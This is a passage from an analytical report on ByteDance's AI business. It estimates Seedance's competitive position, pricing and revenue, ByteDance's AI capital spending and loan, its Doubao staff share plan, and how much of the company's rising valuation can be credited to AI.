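| **Seedance 2.0** | 1121 | $22.45 |

Each score has a margin of error of 15 to 18 points, so Seedance 2.5 could be anywhere from first to seventh. It was also by far the most expensive, at nearly three times the price of Wan 3.0 and 13 times that of FLUX 3 Max.

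Evaluators hardly preferred Seedance 2.5 to its predecessor. On the usual Elo scale, its 17-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons. On Arena, a separate site where the public votes, Seedance 2.0 ranked sixth and 2.5 seventh in mid-November, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). These results may understate the new version's improvements, because a vote between two short clips probably doesn't test long scenes, dozens of reference files or editing.

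Seedance has lost a clear lead, though. In mid-June, Seedance 2.0 shared first place with Alibaba's HappyHorse in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, 112 points ahead of the third-placed model. By late August, it was 7 points ahead of MiniMax H3 in the firm's *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. The two leaderboards test different tasks, so the size of the drop in Seedance's lead is uncertain.

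Competitors are also cutting prices. Vidu Q4, from the Chinese start-up Shengshu, came out on 8 October at as little as 0.09 yuan a second, according to 光锥智能's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* (2026). In early November, Google's newest video model took first place on both of Arena's video rankings, and its price fell by 30%. Later that month, the start-up Sand.ai released MAGI-2, which also makes 30-second clips, at less than a sixth of Seedance 2.5's price, according to 自由時報's *AI影片生成再掀價格戰！MAGI-2一次生成30秒 費用不到Seedance 2.5的六分之一* (2026).

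To match MAGI-2's price, ByteDance would have to cut Seedance's by at least 83%. If the reported 70% gross margin on Seedance is right, every yuan of sales costs 0.30 yuan to provide, so any cut deeper than 70% would lose money unless generating video also became cheaper. ByteDance has responded more modestly with Flash, which costs about a third less than the full version abroad. The company says Flash is nearly twice as fast, which probably makes it cheaper to run.

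### Who pays for it?

Makers of short dramas were among the first big users. A week after Seedance 2.0 came out, people were queuing for more than 10 hours a day to use it, according to 钛媒体's *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了*. In July, one tracker estimated that Seedance accounted for over 80% of daily AI video consumption and Kling, its main Chinese rival, for about 14%, according to 铑科技's *面对Seedance 2.5的野心，可灵如何选择应对？* (2026). The article does not explain which customers the tracker counted.

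By September, that market looked less secure. 钛媒体's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价* said that AI short dramas had peaked and that producers were competing so hard that they made no money. Seedance's buyers had almost no bargaining power in the first half of the year, but its prices were now starting to fall.

ByteDance is also pursuing film and television, where customers have larger budgets. In October it gave 20 studios and directors early access to the 4K version of Seedance 2.5, and about 20 productions were testing it, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026). Two popular Chinese series have used Seedance, one to create a seal and the other a mudslide, according to 文娱价值官's *进剧组、入片场、登银幕* (2026). That article reads like promotion, but the use is believable because such shots are expensive to film and last only a few seconds.

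Seedance's largest customers in China are internet companies. Tencent is among the top three by both tokens and revenue, and the video site Bilibili is in the top ten. Manufacturers, retailers, hospitals and other companies outside the internet sector make up over a quarter of customers by number, according to 凤凰网科技's *Seedance海外收入占比达50%，过去半年增长近5倍* (2026). Some robotics companies use Seedance to generate training data.

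Tencent could become a less reliable customer because it now has a reason to move some of its spending to Kling. In November it appeared as a Kling shareholder, alongside Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, after a funding round that valued Kling at about $18 billion, 光锥智能 reported in *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* (2026).

Some customers abroad reach Seedance through resellers. Higgsfield, an American start-up with about 150 employees, has no video model of its own and sells access to Seedance, Kling and Google's Veo, according to 钛媒体's *字节 Seedance 爆火背后，藏着一只 50 亿美元的独角兽*. Resellers bring in customers ByteDance might not reach, but also make it easy for those customers to switch to a cheaper model.

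Consumers mostly pay for Seedance through subscriptions to other ByteDance products. ByteDance put Seedance 2.5 into its creative app Jimeng and the paid version of Doubao a week before developers could buy access. It had already added Seedance 2.0 to its video editor CapCut for paying users in the United States, Japan, parts of Europe and several other regions, according to DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. CapCut subscribers pay for the whole editor, so it is hard to say how much of the fee is for Seedance.

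### How much does Seedance earn?

ByteDance does not publish Seedance's revenue, but Tan Dai has said it makes up "more than half" of model revenue. If that share applies to July's $4 billion run rate, Seedance was bringing in at least $2 billion a year, or about 1.1 billion yuan a month.

That is close to the rumoured monthly figure that Tan had called too high in June. Sales may have grown to that level by July. The $4 billion may also include income that Tan left out of "model revenue", in which case the estimate for Seedance is too high. But the estimate could be too low if ByteDance records CapCut and Jimeng subscriptions elsewhere.

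Overseas revenue rose nearly fivefold in the six months to early November, a person close to Volcano Engine told 36Kr, according to TechNode. That period began only about a month after the worldwide launch, so some of the growth came from the first customers signing up.

The analyst Tian Feng said in Zhang Weilan's *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming’s ascent to Asia’s richest* (2026), a Global Times article, that Seedance had turned generative AI into a business with "real cash flow". Tian gave no figures, but a comparison with OpenAI's Sora, which OpenAI shut down in 2026, supports the general point. 铑科技 cites rough estimates that Sora cost about $15 million a day to run, while the app earned only about $1.4 million in total. Only 1% of users were still using it after 30 days. Sora's users mostly tried it for fun, whereas many of Seedance's customers make videos to sell, so they have a reason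 to keep paying.

### Hollywood's complaints

Seedance 2.0 could produce convincing clips of famous film characters, and American studios objected within days of its release. Disney and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters in February 2026. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards. The Next Web reported that pressure from Hollywood delayed Seedance 2.0 for weeks. Developers outside China got access about two months after the Chinese release.

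On 17 August, ByteDance and the MPA signed a global memorandum of understanding. After the release of Seedance 2.5, the MPA publicly acknowledged ByteDance's progress in protecting copyright. Also in August, Disney made a deal with TikTok that lets creators use characters and clips from hundreds of Marvel, Pixar, *Star Wars* and other titles in short videos, but the deal does not appear to let Seedance customers sell films about Marvel heroes.

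凤凰网科技 credited these agreements with driving Seedance's growth abroad. That is doubtful as the main explanation, because the overseas share was already almost half in June, two months before either agreement. If the share was still about half in November, sales in China must have grown roughly as fast as sales abroad between June and November, without help from the Hollywood agreements. The agreements probably matter more for future sales to large studios, which would be reluctant to use a tool that their trade association was threatening to sue over.

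### The AI inside the advertising business

AI can raise ByteDance's advertising revenue even if the company doesn't sell any AI products. Better recommendations keep people watching longer, which creates more chances to show ads, and better targeting makes each ad more likely to lead to a sale.

Suppose a shop on Douyin agrees to pay 20 yuan in advertising for each sale. ByteDance shows the shop's ad to 10,000 people, 10 of them buy, and ByteDance earns 200 yuan. If a better AI model picks the viewers and 11 of them buy, ByteDance earns 220 yuan for the same number of ads. The extra 20 yuan comes entirely from the better model, but ByteDance records it as advertising revenue because the shop bought advertising.

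AI also makes ads cheaper to produce. In June, ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 mini for online shops and marketers, priced at about 0.5 yuan per second of video, according to 钛媒体's *火山引擎发布Seedance 2.0 mini，API将于近期上线*. At that price, a seller could make 20 versions of a 15-second ad for 150 yuan, test them all and spend the rest of the budget on the one that sells best. ByteDance might then record 150 yuan in revenue from the model and several thousand from advertising.

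ByteDance's advertising business is so large that even a small improvement would be worth a lot. Assuming advertising made up half of its $200 billion revenue in 2025, a 2% increase in ad revenue would add $2 billion a year. That is as much as the estimate for all of Seedance, and more of it would probably be profit, since ByteDance would be earning more from ads it already shows.

ByteDance can measure such effects by giving a new model to some users and comparing them with the rest. Outsiders see at most total advertising revenue, which also depends on the economy, the number of ads and how many sellers compete to place them. Growth in that revenue therefore can't all be credited to AI, and the AI involved may not be new.

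The two kinds of income can also come from the same customer. A producer can pay ByteDance to generate a drama with Seedance, release it on Hongguo, ByteDance's free short-drama app, and buy ads on Douyin to promote it. If cheaper video leads producers to make more dramas, ByteDance could gain from the extra viewing and advertising even while competition lowers Seedance's price.

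## What does ByteDance spend on AI, and who pays for it?

In May 2026, ByteDance planned to spend more than 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) on AI infrastructure that year. By September it was considering as much as $70 billion. Its advertising and shopping businesses pay for most of this, but in September it also arranged a bank loan of $29.6 billion, its largest offshore loan so far.

### Plans and actual spending

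*Capital expenditure* is spending on things that last for years, which for ByteDance's AI work mainly means data centres and chips. The figures come from unnamed people who described the company's plans to reporters, and the 2026 plan has grown quickly:

| Reported | Year of spending | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 plan | 2026 | 160 billion yuan ($24 billion) | preliminary |
| May 2026 | 2026 | over 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) | planned |
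| September 2026 | 2026 | up to $70 billion | under discussion |
| September 2026 | 2027 | possibly $100 billion | depends on business conditions |

The first two amounts come from Feng (2026), *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, and the others from 丁 (2026), *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*. According to 丁, $70 billion would be more than twice what ByteDance spent in 2025. That puts the 2025 total below $35 billion.

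None of the 2026 figures shows what ByteDance has spent. If it followed the May plan at an even pace, it had spent about $20 billion by the end of August. To reach $70 billion, it would have to spend $50 billion in the next four months, five times its earlier monthly rate. Deposits on chips for later years could account for some of that, or ByteDance may have exceeded the May plan well before September. Even so, spending in 2026 could easily be far below $70 billion.

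Dina (2026) is generous in writing, in *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*, that $70 billion a year would put ByteDance in the same bracket as the American giants. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend up to $725 billion between them in 2026, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026). That averages about $181 billion each, more than two and a half times ByteDance's highest figure.

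ByteDance's AI spending looks much larger when compared with that of other Chinese companies. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) puts AI spending by China's technology giants at $139 billion, twice its earlier level. Spending of $70 billion would be about half of that. Smaller laboratories can't keep up. DeepSeek's founder said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

### What the money buys

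Most of the money goes on data centres and the equipment inside them. Besides AI chips, a data centre needs memory, networking, cooling and a large supply of electricity. The building and its power equipment count as capital expenditure, while the electricity is a running cost. ByteDance has not published a breakdown of its spending by item, or between China and other countries.

One of Feng's sources attributed the increase in the 2026 budget, from 160 billion yuan to over 200 billion, to a growing commitment to AI and higher memory chip prices. The part of the increase that covers higher chip prices raises AI spending without buying any extra computing.

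ByteDance is also reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.9 billion) a year by 2030 on substrates, the small layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of a computer (Wang, 2026, *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*). Huawei's chip arm and the chip designer Hygon are competing for the same scarce supply.

Some caution is warranted about the substrate figure because it equals half of the May budget for 2026. If substrates were a tenth of the cost of a finished chip, $14.9 billion would be enough for about $149 billion of chips a year. Either ByteDance expects to spend far more by 2030 than it has discussed, or the figure covers more than substrates.

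### Why ByteDance cannot simply buy Nvidia chips

ByteDance needs permission from both the US and Chinese governments to buy Nvidia's better AI chips for use in China. Feng reported that by May 2026 the US had approved exports of one of these chips, the H200, but China had not yet allowed its companies to import it. According to Dina, US export controls still limited ByteDance's access to Nvidia's advanced chips in September.

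Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and ByteDance has set aside a larger share of its budget for them. This also protects ByteDance if Washington changes its policy. Liu (2026) reports in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?* that analysts expect some of the money to go to second-tier Chinese chipmakers, with Iluvatar CoreX in the best position.

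Weaker chips can make the same amount of computing more expensive. Suppose a Chinese chip costs as much as an Nvidia chip but does only 60% of the work. ByteDance would need about 167 Chinese chips to replace 100 from Nvidia, along with more space and probably more electricity. Its engineers would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. A dollar of ByteDance's capital expenditure may therefore buy less computing than a dollar of Meta's.

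ByteDance also hopes to have a new CPU of its own ready in early 2027, and the American chipmaker Qualcomm is helping it speed up the work and secure manufacturing capacity, according to Chen (2026) in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU*. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) presented the project in *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* as an AI accelerator to rival Nvidia's.

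The difference matters because a CPU runs ordinary software and coordinates the other chips in a server, while an accelerator does the huge number of parallel calculations that an AI model needs. ByteDance could use many CPUs to run the code that AI agents write, but they would not end its reliance on Nvidia. Chen's account is more specific and probably more reliable.

Dina also mentions custom chips based on the Arm and RISC-V designs, as well as Qualcomm chips for *inference*, which means running a finished model. Inference is easier to move away from Nvidia than training because each request needs far fewer chips working together. But relying on Qualcomm still leaves ByteDance exposed to US government decisions.

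A Chinese company can also rent computing from a data centre abroad. Export controls have mainly covered the sale and shipment of chips, so a foreign owner can buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese customer use them over the internet. The customer gets better chips but depends on the owner, and on the US government not extending its rules to remote use. Payments on short rental contracts reduce profit immediately and don't count as capital expenditure, so a capital budget of $30 billion or $70 billion may leave out part of what ByteDance pays for computing.

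### How AI spending reaches the profit figure

Buying a chip reduces a company's cash at once but its profit only gradually. Accountants spread the price over the years the company expects to use the chip, and the yearly charge is called *depreciation*. Salaries, electricity and repairs normally reduce profit in the year the company pays for them.

Suppose ByteDance buys a $300,000 AI server and expects it to last five years. It also pays a researcher $200,000 a year and spends $40,000 a year on electricity and upkeep.

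| | Cash paid in year 1 | Cash paid in each later year | Cost deducted from profit each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | $300,000 | 0 | $60,000 |
| Researcher | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Electricity and upkeep | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $540,000 | $240,000 | $300,000 |

Over five years, ByteDance's cash payments and the costs it deducts from profit both total $1.5 million. In the first year, however, it pays out $240,000 more than it deducts. If a better chip makes the server useless after three years, ByteDance has to deduct the remaining $120,000 immediately.

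### Why profit fell in the first half of 2026

ByteDance made a profit of about $20 billion in the first half, roughly $6 billion to $9 billion less than if profit had grown as fast as revenue. The Information's sources linked the fall in profit to AI investment, but depreciation rules suggest that new data centres caused less than half of the shortfall.

To see why, assume that ByteDance spent $35 billion in 2025, the most that the reports allow, and $15 billion in the first half of 2026, with purchases spread evenly over each period, and that the purchases last five years. Depreciation on them would have risen from about $0.9 billion in the first half of 2025 to $4.25 billion in the first half of 2026, an increase of about $3.4 billion before tax. Even if ByteDance had spent at an annual rate of $70 billion since January, the increase would be only $4.4 billion.

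Most of the remaining shortfall must come from costs that reduce profit immediately. For AI, these include researchers' pay, rented computing and the electricity needed to answer Doubao's users for free. Some of the shortfall may be unrelated to AI. For example, the US deal closed in January, so ByteDance may have begun sharing its American profit with the new joint venture during this half-year.

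Linda产业笔记 (2026), in *张一鸣的1050亿，是市场预支给他的*, describes the gap between ByteDance's rising revenue and falling profit as the company's bet on the future, and correctly notes that AI spending is partly a current expense and partly capital expenditure. But the gap so far reflects only a small part of that bet, because ByteDance has not yet deducted most of the cost of the new equipment from its profit.

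If ByteDance spends $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027 on equipment that lasts five years, depreciation on those purchases alone would reach $34 billion a year. ByteDance's entire profit in 2025 was about $42 billion. The real charge would be somewhat lower because some of the money would go to buildings, which last much longer than chips. Under the smaller May plan, the 2026 purchases would add only about $6 billion a year.

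So profit could keep falling for several years even if ByteDance stopped increasing its AI budget. Revenue from advertising, shopping and AI would have to grow enough to cover the depreciation and the usual rise in other costs.

### The $29.6 billion loan

In June 2026, ByteDance began preliminary talks with banks about borrowing $20 billion. Banks offered more than $30 billion, so ByteDance raised the amount to $29.6 billion, Bloomberg reported on 3 September. The loan was Asia's second-largest dollar loan of the year, after a $40 billion loan to the Japanese investment group SoftBank in March.

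Citigroup and JPMorgan are coordinating the three-year loan, which can be extended to up to five years. On 3 September the banks were still settling how much each would lend, and nobody had signed the agreement. Later Chinese commentaries, including Linda产业笔记's, treat the loan as complete. ByteDance's previous offshore loan, in 2024, was for $10.8 billion from about 20 lenders.

The interest rate starts at 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark based on the cost of borrowing dollars overnight against US government debt. ByteDance paid 0.85 points above SOFR on its previous loan. The lower margin saves it about $50 million a year on $29.6 billion. If SOFR were 4%, interest would total about $1.4 billion a year, or 3% of ByteDance's 2025 profit.

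According to 丁, this is among the lowest rates any Chinese technology company has paid on a loan of this kind. The banks evidently think ByteDance will repay them, but that is weak evidence that its AI products will succeed, because lenders get back the same amount however well Doubao does and can rely on the income from Douyin and TikTok. Banks were also short of large borrowers, because Asia's loan market had just had its weakest first half in 16 years.

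The loan's stated purpose is "general corporate purposes", which could include AI, buybacks or the repayment of older debts. Linda产业笔记 points out that the loan is larger than ByteDance's profit for the first half of 2026, and argues that ByteDance can no longer pay for the AI race out of its own cash flow. Whether that is true depends on which spending plan the company follows.

The table below assumes that ByteDance earns $40 billion in 2026, twice its first-half profit, and that investors sell it all $6 billion of the shares it offered to buy in November. It also includes the $6 billion ByteDance got from selling Moonton, a mobile games developer that 丁 calls the core of ByteDance's games business.

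| | If it spends $30 billion | If it spends $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Capital expenditure | −$30 billion | −$70 billion |
| Buyback from investors | −$6 billion | −$6 billion |
| Balance before the loan and the sale | $4 billion | −$36 billion |
| Loan and sale of Moonton | $35.6 billion | $35.6 billion |
| Final balance | $39.6 billion | −$0.4 billion |

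Under the May plan, ByteDance could pay for everything out of profit. If it spent $70 billion, it would need almost exactly what the loan and the sale of Moonton bring in, on top of its profit. The match is partly luck, because the table leaves out ByteDance's existing savings and the cost of buying shares from staff. The table also understates incoming cash, since depreciation reduces profit without using cash that year. Still, the loan makes more sense if ByteDance expects to spend well above $30 billion.

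ByteDance may also have borrowed without needing the money. About 70% of its revenue comes from China, and moving profits out of the country can mean extra taxes and currency controls. A dollar loan may be a convenient way to pay for data centres abroad or to buy shares from foreign investors. 钛媒体 suggests that ByteDance is using cheap debt to pay for buybacks so that it can keep its own cash for AI. Because money is interchangeable, outsiders cannot tell whether loans or ByteDance's own cash paid for its AI chips.

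AI customers cover only a small part of the cost. The large-model business had an annual revenue run rate of $4 billion in July, equal to 13% of the May capital budget, which doesn't include salaries and electricity. ByteDance seems to want business customers to pay more. It began moving AI resources from consumer products to business products after some senior managers visited Anthropic, according to a LatePost report cited by 字母榜.

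Douyin's rival Kuaishou raised outside money for its video generator, Kling, by selling part of it to investors. In June, 字母榜 asked whether ByteDance might do the same with Doubao. Selling part of Doubao would be harder because its models also serve Douyin, the cloud business and CapCut. ByteDance also needs outside money less than Kuaishou does.

### What are the 300 million shares for AI staff?

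In the November letter that announced the buyback, ByteDance also told investors that it intended to give AI staff 300 million shares whose value depends on how well the AI business does, Ζαφειροπούλου reported. These are very unlikely to be ordinary ByteDance shares, because the company has only about 1.66 billion of those, and 300 million would be worth $72 billion at the buyback price of $241.35. Issuing that many new ordinary shares would also cut Zhang's stake from 21% to about 17.8%.

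The 300 million units are probably "Doubao shares", which ByteDance introduced in October 2025 for staff who work on its AI models. Holders of these *virtual shares* own no part of ByteDance, but the company sets a price for each unit and offers to buy units back. The description in the letter fits this plan well, and AI staff already had share plans of their own. But no report has confirmed that the units are Doubao shares, so they could belong to a new plan.

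ByteDance has raised the price of Doubao shares much faster than the price of its ordinary staff options:

| Date | Doubao share | ByteDance staff option |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $10.00 (grant price) | $200.41 |
| April 2026 | $13.08 | $229.50 |
| June 2026 | $14.85 | $235.50 |
| August–September 2026 | $17.02 | $241.35 |
| Total increase | 70% | 20% |

The grant price comes from 字母榜. The April and June prices come from 凤凰网科技's *消息称字节Seed豆包股价格升至14.85美元* (2026), and the August price from its *字节调整豆包股价格至17.02美元，并开启现金兑换豆包股窗口* (2026). ByteDance first offered to buy back Doubao shares in April.

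The plan mainly covers the model teams in Seed and people who work on the Doubao app. Since May, eligible Seed staff have been able to take their annual bonus in Doubao shares. In August, ByteDance increased its grants and let staff exchange some cash pay for units, capped at 20% to 30% of total pay in the known cases.

For example, an engineer who gives up $17,020 in cash gets 1,000 units. If ByteDance later buys the units back at a 30% higher price, the engineer receives about $22,100. Staff who make this exchange are in effect lending ByteDance part of their pay, and they lose money if the price falls.

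At $17.02 each, 300 million Doubao shares would be worth about $5.1 billion. They would not reduce Zhang's 21% stake, because ByteDance would not have to issue any ordinary shares. But if ByteDance bought back all the Doubao shares at that price, Zhang's 21% share of the cost would be about $1.1 billion. The net cost would be lower if staff had given up cash pay for some of the Doubao shares.

A rising share price also makes the plan more expensive, because international accounting rules require a company that promises staff cash payments based on a share price to record a higher cost when that price rises. If employees already held all 300 million units, a $4 increase would eventually reduce ByteDance's pre-tax profit by $1.2 billion. Success in AI could therefore lower reported profit for a while by raising the share price.

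The plan gives ByteDance a way to compete for researchers. The price of ordinary ByteDance options depends mostly on advertising and shopping, so even a major advance in AI might hardly change it. 字母榜 argues that Doubao shares also give future investors a starting point for valuing the AI business, but it would be a weak one because ByteDance sets the price itself and no outside investor has paid it. Calculating the value of the whole AI business from the unit price also requires the total number of units, and 300 million may be only some of them.

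### Zhang's target for 2029 or 2030

Zhang recently asked ByteDance's AI team to match the leading American laboratories within three years, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Ζαφειροπούλου. That would mean about the end of 2029. In 钛媒体's more cautious account, he told an internal meeting that ByteDance could compete with the world's best AI companies but would catch up in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest.

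The two versions could easily describe the same remarks, but one gives a deadline and the other the best case. The cautious version fits better with Zhang's refusal to speed up progress through distillation. Neither includes a measure of success, and ByteDance could match the Americans in video generation, where it is already strong, years before it matches them in language models.

The target means heavy spending will probably continue for years. If ByteDance spent $100 billion a year from 2027 to 2029, the total would be $300 billion, about seven times its 2025 profit. The four American companies are spending more than twice that total in 2026 alone. ByteDance would have to improve faster than the laboratories it wants to catch, probably with less computing power and worse chips.

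Zhang has more freedom to try this than the head of a listed company would. Outside shareholders can't easily sell when profit falls, and his super-voting shares make it very hard for them to replace management. He also bears more of the cost than anyone else. With a 21% stake, he loses about $2.1 billion for every $10 billion that ByteDance spends on AI without a return.

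## How much of the rise in value is due to AI?

AI probably explains part of the rise in ByteDance's valuation, but not nearly all of the rise in Zhang's fortune. Bloomberg's estimate of his fortune grew by $48 billion between March 2025 and September 2026. Roughly a third to two-fifths of that gain came from investors paying more for each dollar of ByteDance's profit, and AI is only one possible reason they did so. The rest came from higher profit and from Bloomberg applying a smaller discount.

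### Who credits AI?

Hurun's Rupert Hoogewerf makes the boldest claim, quoted by the Associated Press, that Zhang's wealth rose 43% in a year, "almost all of it on the back of AI". He pointed to Doubao being China's most used AI assistant, but usage doesn't show how much Doubao earns. He also counted 160 people on the rich list, one in ten, who now make their money from AI.

Sales of AI products are far too small to support the claim. ByteDance's revenue was about $28 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. At July's rate, its whole large-model business would bring in $2 billion in six months, only 7% of that increase even if the business had earned nothing in 2025. Hoogewerf's claim is closer to the truth if he also counts the AI that recommends videos and chooses ads, but ByteDance has used such software since 2012, so it is a poor explanation for a jump in 2026.

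The rise in Hurun's valuation of ByteDance may not be due to AI at all. Its October 2025 estimate implied a valuation of about $330 billion, ten times ByteDance's 2024 profit. Its 2026 valuation of about $491 billion is just under ten times $50 billion, the widely quoted figure for 2025 profit. If Hurun used that figure, its profit multiple hardly changed, and the whole increase came from a profit estimate that was probably too high.

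Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, credits Zhang's persistence, telling Bloomberg that Zhang "stayed on course" and kept increasing his investment in AI, according to Burleigh. Su also noted that Zhang backed AI in 2023 while American officials were scrutinising TikTok, according to a Tech商业 essay on Huxiu. His judgement is about strategy and could be right whatever share of the valuation comes from AI.

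Burleigh's headline goes further and attributes the $92 billion that Zhang has gained since 2019 to AI. But Bloomberg already put his fortune at $57.5 billion in March 2025. Nearly half of the gain therefore came before ByteDance released Seedance and before Doubao overtook DeepSeek.

Linda产业笔记 accepts that Doubao and Seedance earn too little to justify the increase, and concludes that investors are paying in advance. It argues that investors see staying out of AI as riskier than investing badly, so they treat a company's huge budget as proof that it is still competing. Its main evidence is that Zhang became Asia's richest person just as ByteDance's profit was falling.

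Another explanation is that ByteDance was undervalued. Ke Yan of DZT Research still thought it was after the June revaluation. In 2021, before ByteDance had a chatbot, a hedge fund bought shares at a valuation of $350 billion. The autumn 2026 buyback price is only 14% higher, although revenue grew by 29% in both 2024 and 2025. If fear of Chinese regulators and an American ban held the price down in between, part of the recent rise is a recovery.

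### What the earnings multiple shows

When profit is flat or falling, a company's valuation can rise only if its earnings multiple does. ByteDance earned about $41 billion in the 12 months to June 2026, judging by the results 董 relayed.

| Valuation | Where it comes from | Multiple of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | autumn 2026 buybacks | 9.8 |
| $558 billion | implied by Bloomberg, September 2026 | 13.6 |
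| $630 billion | Caplight, September 2026 | 15.4 |

In March 2025, Bloomberg valued ByteDance at $365 billion, about 11 times its 2024 profit. The table below splits the increase since then by cause. It first applies the old multiple to the new profit, then raises the multiple, and finally cuts Bloomberg's discount from 25% to 10%.

| Cause | ByteDance's valuation | Zhang's fortune |
|---|---|---|
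| Higher profit | +$88 billion | +$13.9 billion |
| Higher multiple | +$105 billion | +$16.5 billion |
| Smaller discount | none | +$17.6 billion |
| Total | +$193 billion | +$48.0 billion |

If the discount changes first, the higher multiple accounts for $19.8 billion of Zhang's gain instead of $16.5 billion. Optimism about AI could explain much of that, but so could relief about the US deal.

Using revenue instead of profit gives quite a different result. Revenue grew by 47% over the same period, to about $228 billion a year. If investors had kept paying the same amount per dollar of revenue, ByteDance would have been worth $537 billion in September, only $21 billion less than Bloomberg's figure. Investors seem to have valued ByteDance almost as if its profit margin had not fallen.

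That partly supports the argument in Linda产业笔记. Investors who see AI spending as an investment would ignore much of its effect on this year's profit. But that only means they didn't value ByteDance less for the spending, not that they paid more because of it.

Investors may also have expected more profit than ByteDance made. When General Atlantic was looking for buyers at $550 billion in February 2026, investors expected yearly profit to reach $48 billion, according to 钛媒体. The asking price was 11.5 times that profit, barely higher than the multiple in March 2025, but 13 times the $42 billion that ByteDance apparently earned in 2025. Some of what now looks like a premium for AI may therefore have been an overestimate of profit.

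The estimate also depends on the starting valuation. The Standard's *TikTok owner ByteDance is tech darling again with US400 billion plus valuation* reported that SoftBank had valued ByteDance at more than $400 billion in December 2024. Fidelity's valuation was above $410 billion and T. Rowe Price's above $450 billion. All three were well above the $365 billion that Bloomberg used in March 2025. With a starting value of $420 billion, roughly their average, the higher multiple would account for only about $36 billion of the rise to $558 billion.

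ByteDance's profit gives its valuation a fairly large cushion, though Linda产业笔记 warns that a valuation built on expectations has none. If investors went back to paying 11 times profit, the company would still be worth about $453 billion, and Zhang's stake about $86 billion after Bloomberg's discount. Both could fall further if AI costs also kept reducing profit.

### What ByteDance's own price suggests

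The autumn buyback price was about 20% higher than the price a year earlier, according to The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation*. ByteDance sets these prices itself, probably too low. But if they were equally low in both years, the increase is still a useful guide to how fast the company's value grew.

ByteDance's revenue grew by about 30% in roughly the same period. If the share price had kept pace with revenue, it would have risen from $200.41 to about $260. ByteDance offered $241.35, or about 7% less per dollar of revenue than a year earlier. Revenue growth can therefore explain the whole increase in price without an AI premium.

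ByteDance's August 2025 valuation of $330 billion was nearly eight times its annual profit, estimated by doubling its first-half profit. On the same basis, the 2026 valuation was ten times profit, so ByteDance did not lower its price to reflect the cost of AI.

If first-half profit had grown as fast as revenue, it would have reached about $27 billion instead of falling to $20 billion, and the $400 billion valuation would be a little over seven times yearly profit. ByteDance's price is consistent with a cautious approach that values the established business at a slightly lower multiple of profit than last year's and adds or subtracts nothing for AI.

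### Does ByteDance have a higher multiple than its peers?

25号观察 reports first-half net profit of $16.8 billion for Tencent and $5.3 billion for Alibaba. The comparison below doubles each company's first-half results to get a yearly figure. The April values are from Hu, who wrote when a seller was asking for more than $600 billion for ByteDance. Tencent's autumn value of 3.2 trillion yuan is from Hoogewerf.

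| Date in 2026 | Company | Value | Multiple of profit | Multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | ByteDance | $600 billion | 15 | 2.5 |
| April | Tencent | $650 billion | 19 | 5.5 |
| April | Alibaba | $300 billion | 28 | 2.0 |
| Autumn | ByteDance (Bloomberg) | $558 billion | 14 | 2.3 |
| Autumn | ByteDance (buyback) | $400 billion | 10 | 1.7 |
| Autumn | Tencent | $476 billion | 14 | 4.0 |
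| Autumn | Meta | $1.7 trillion | – | 7.3 |

To be valued at only 14 times its annual profit, Meta would have to make a profit of about $121 billion a year, more than half its revenue. That is very unlikely, so investors almost certainly pay more per dollar of profit for Meta than for ByteDance.

Tencent is the most useful comparison. In the autumn it had the same multiple as ByteDance, even on Bloomberg's high valuation of ByteDance, although Tencent's revenue was growing by only about 10% a year. Investors normally pay more for faster growth. If they were also paying a large premium for ByteDance's AI, something else must have offset it, such as the difficulty of selling unlisted shares.

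Alibaba's multiple of 28 is weaker evidence of investors' optimism, because Alibaba kept only 7% of its revenue as profit. A company whose profit is temporarily low can have a very high multiple without being expensive.

The comparison also weakens the idea that investors reward AI spending in itself. Tencent and Alibaba are each on course to invest more than 200 billion yuan a year, according to 25号观察, about as much as ByteDance planned in May. Yet Tencent's value fell by roughly a quarter between April and the autumn, so ByteDance's rise wasn't part of a general rush to buy big Chinese companies with large AI budgets.

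### What would the AI business be worth on its own?

No published estimate seems to value each of ByteDance's businesses separately. Hu comes closest, describing Douyin as the domestic anchor, TikTok as the global growth engine and AI as the source of the latest premium, but doesn't say how large that premium is. Hu gives a value only for the American joint venture, at about $14 billion. ByteDance's 19.9% stake in it equals half a percent of ByteDance's total valuation.

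Investments in ByteDance's AI units also provide little evidence of AI's contribution. Tech商业 reports that the company's drug-discovery subsidiary raised $290 million from investors including HSG, but doesn't give a valuation.

Other Chinese AI companies offer a rough guide. Zhipu, a listed model developer, recently began raising $5 billion through shares and convertible bonds, according to 凤凰网. In July, its sales were running at about $1 billion a year. If the $5 billion were a tenth of Zhipu's market value, an assumption made purely for illustration, investors would be valuing the company at $50 billion, or about 50 times its yearly sales.

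Kling gives a similar result. Its funding round valued it at $18 billion, and one tracker estimated that Seedance had nearly six times its share of AI video use. Scaling up Kling's valuation would make Seedance worth about $100 billion, again around 50 times sales. Applying different sales multiples to ByteDance's $4 billion run rate gives:

| Assumed multiple of sales | Value of the AI business | Share of $558 billion |
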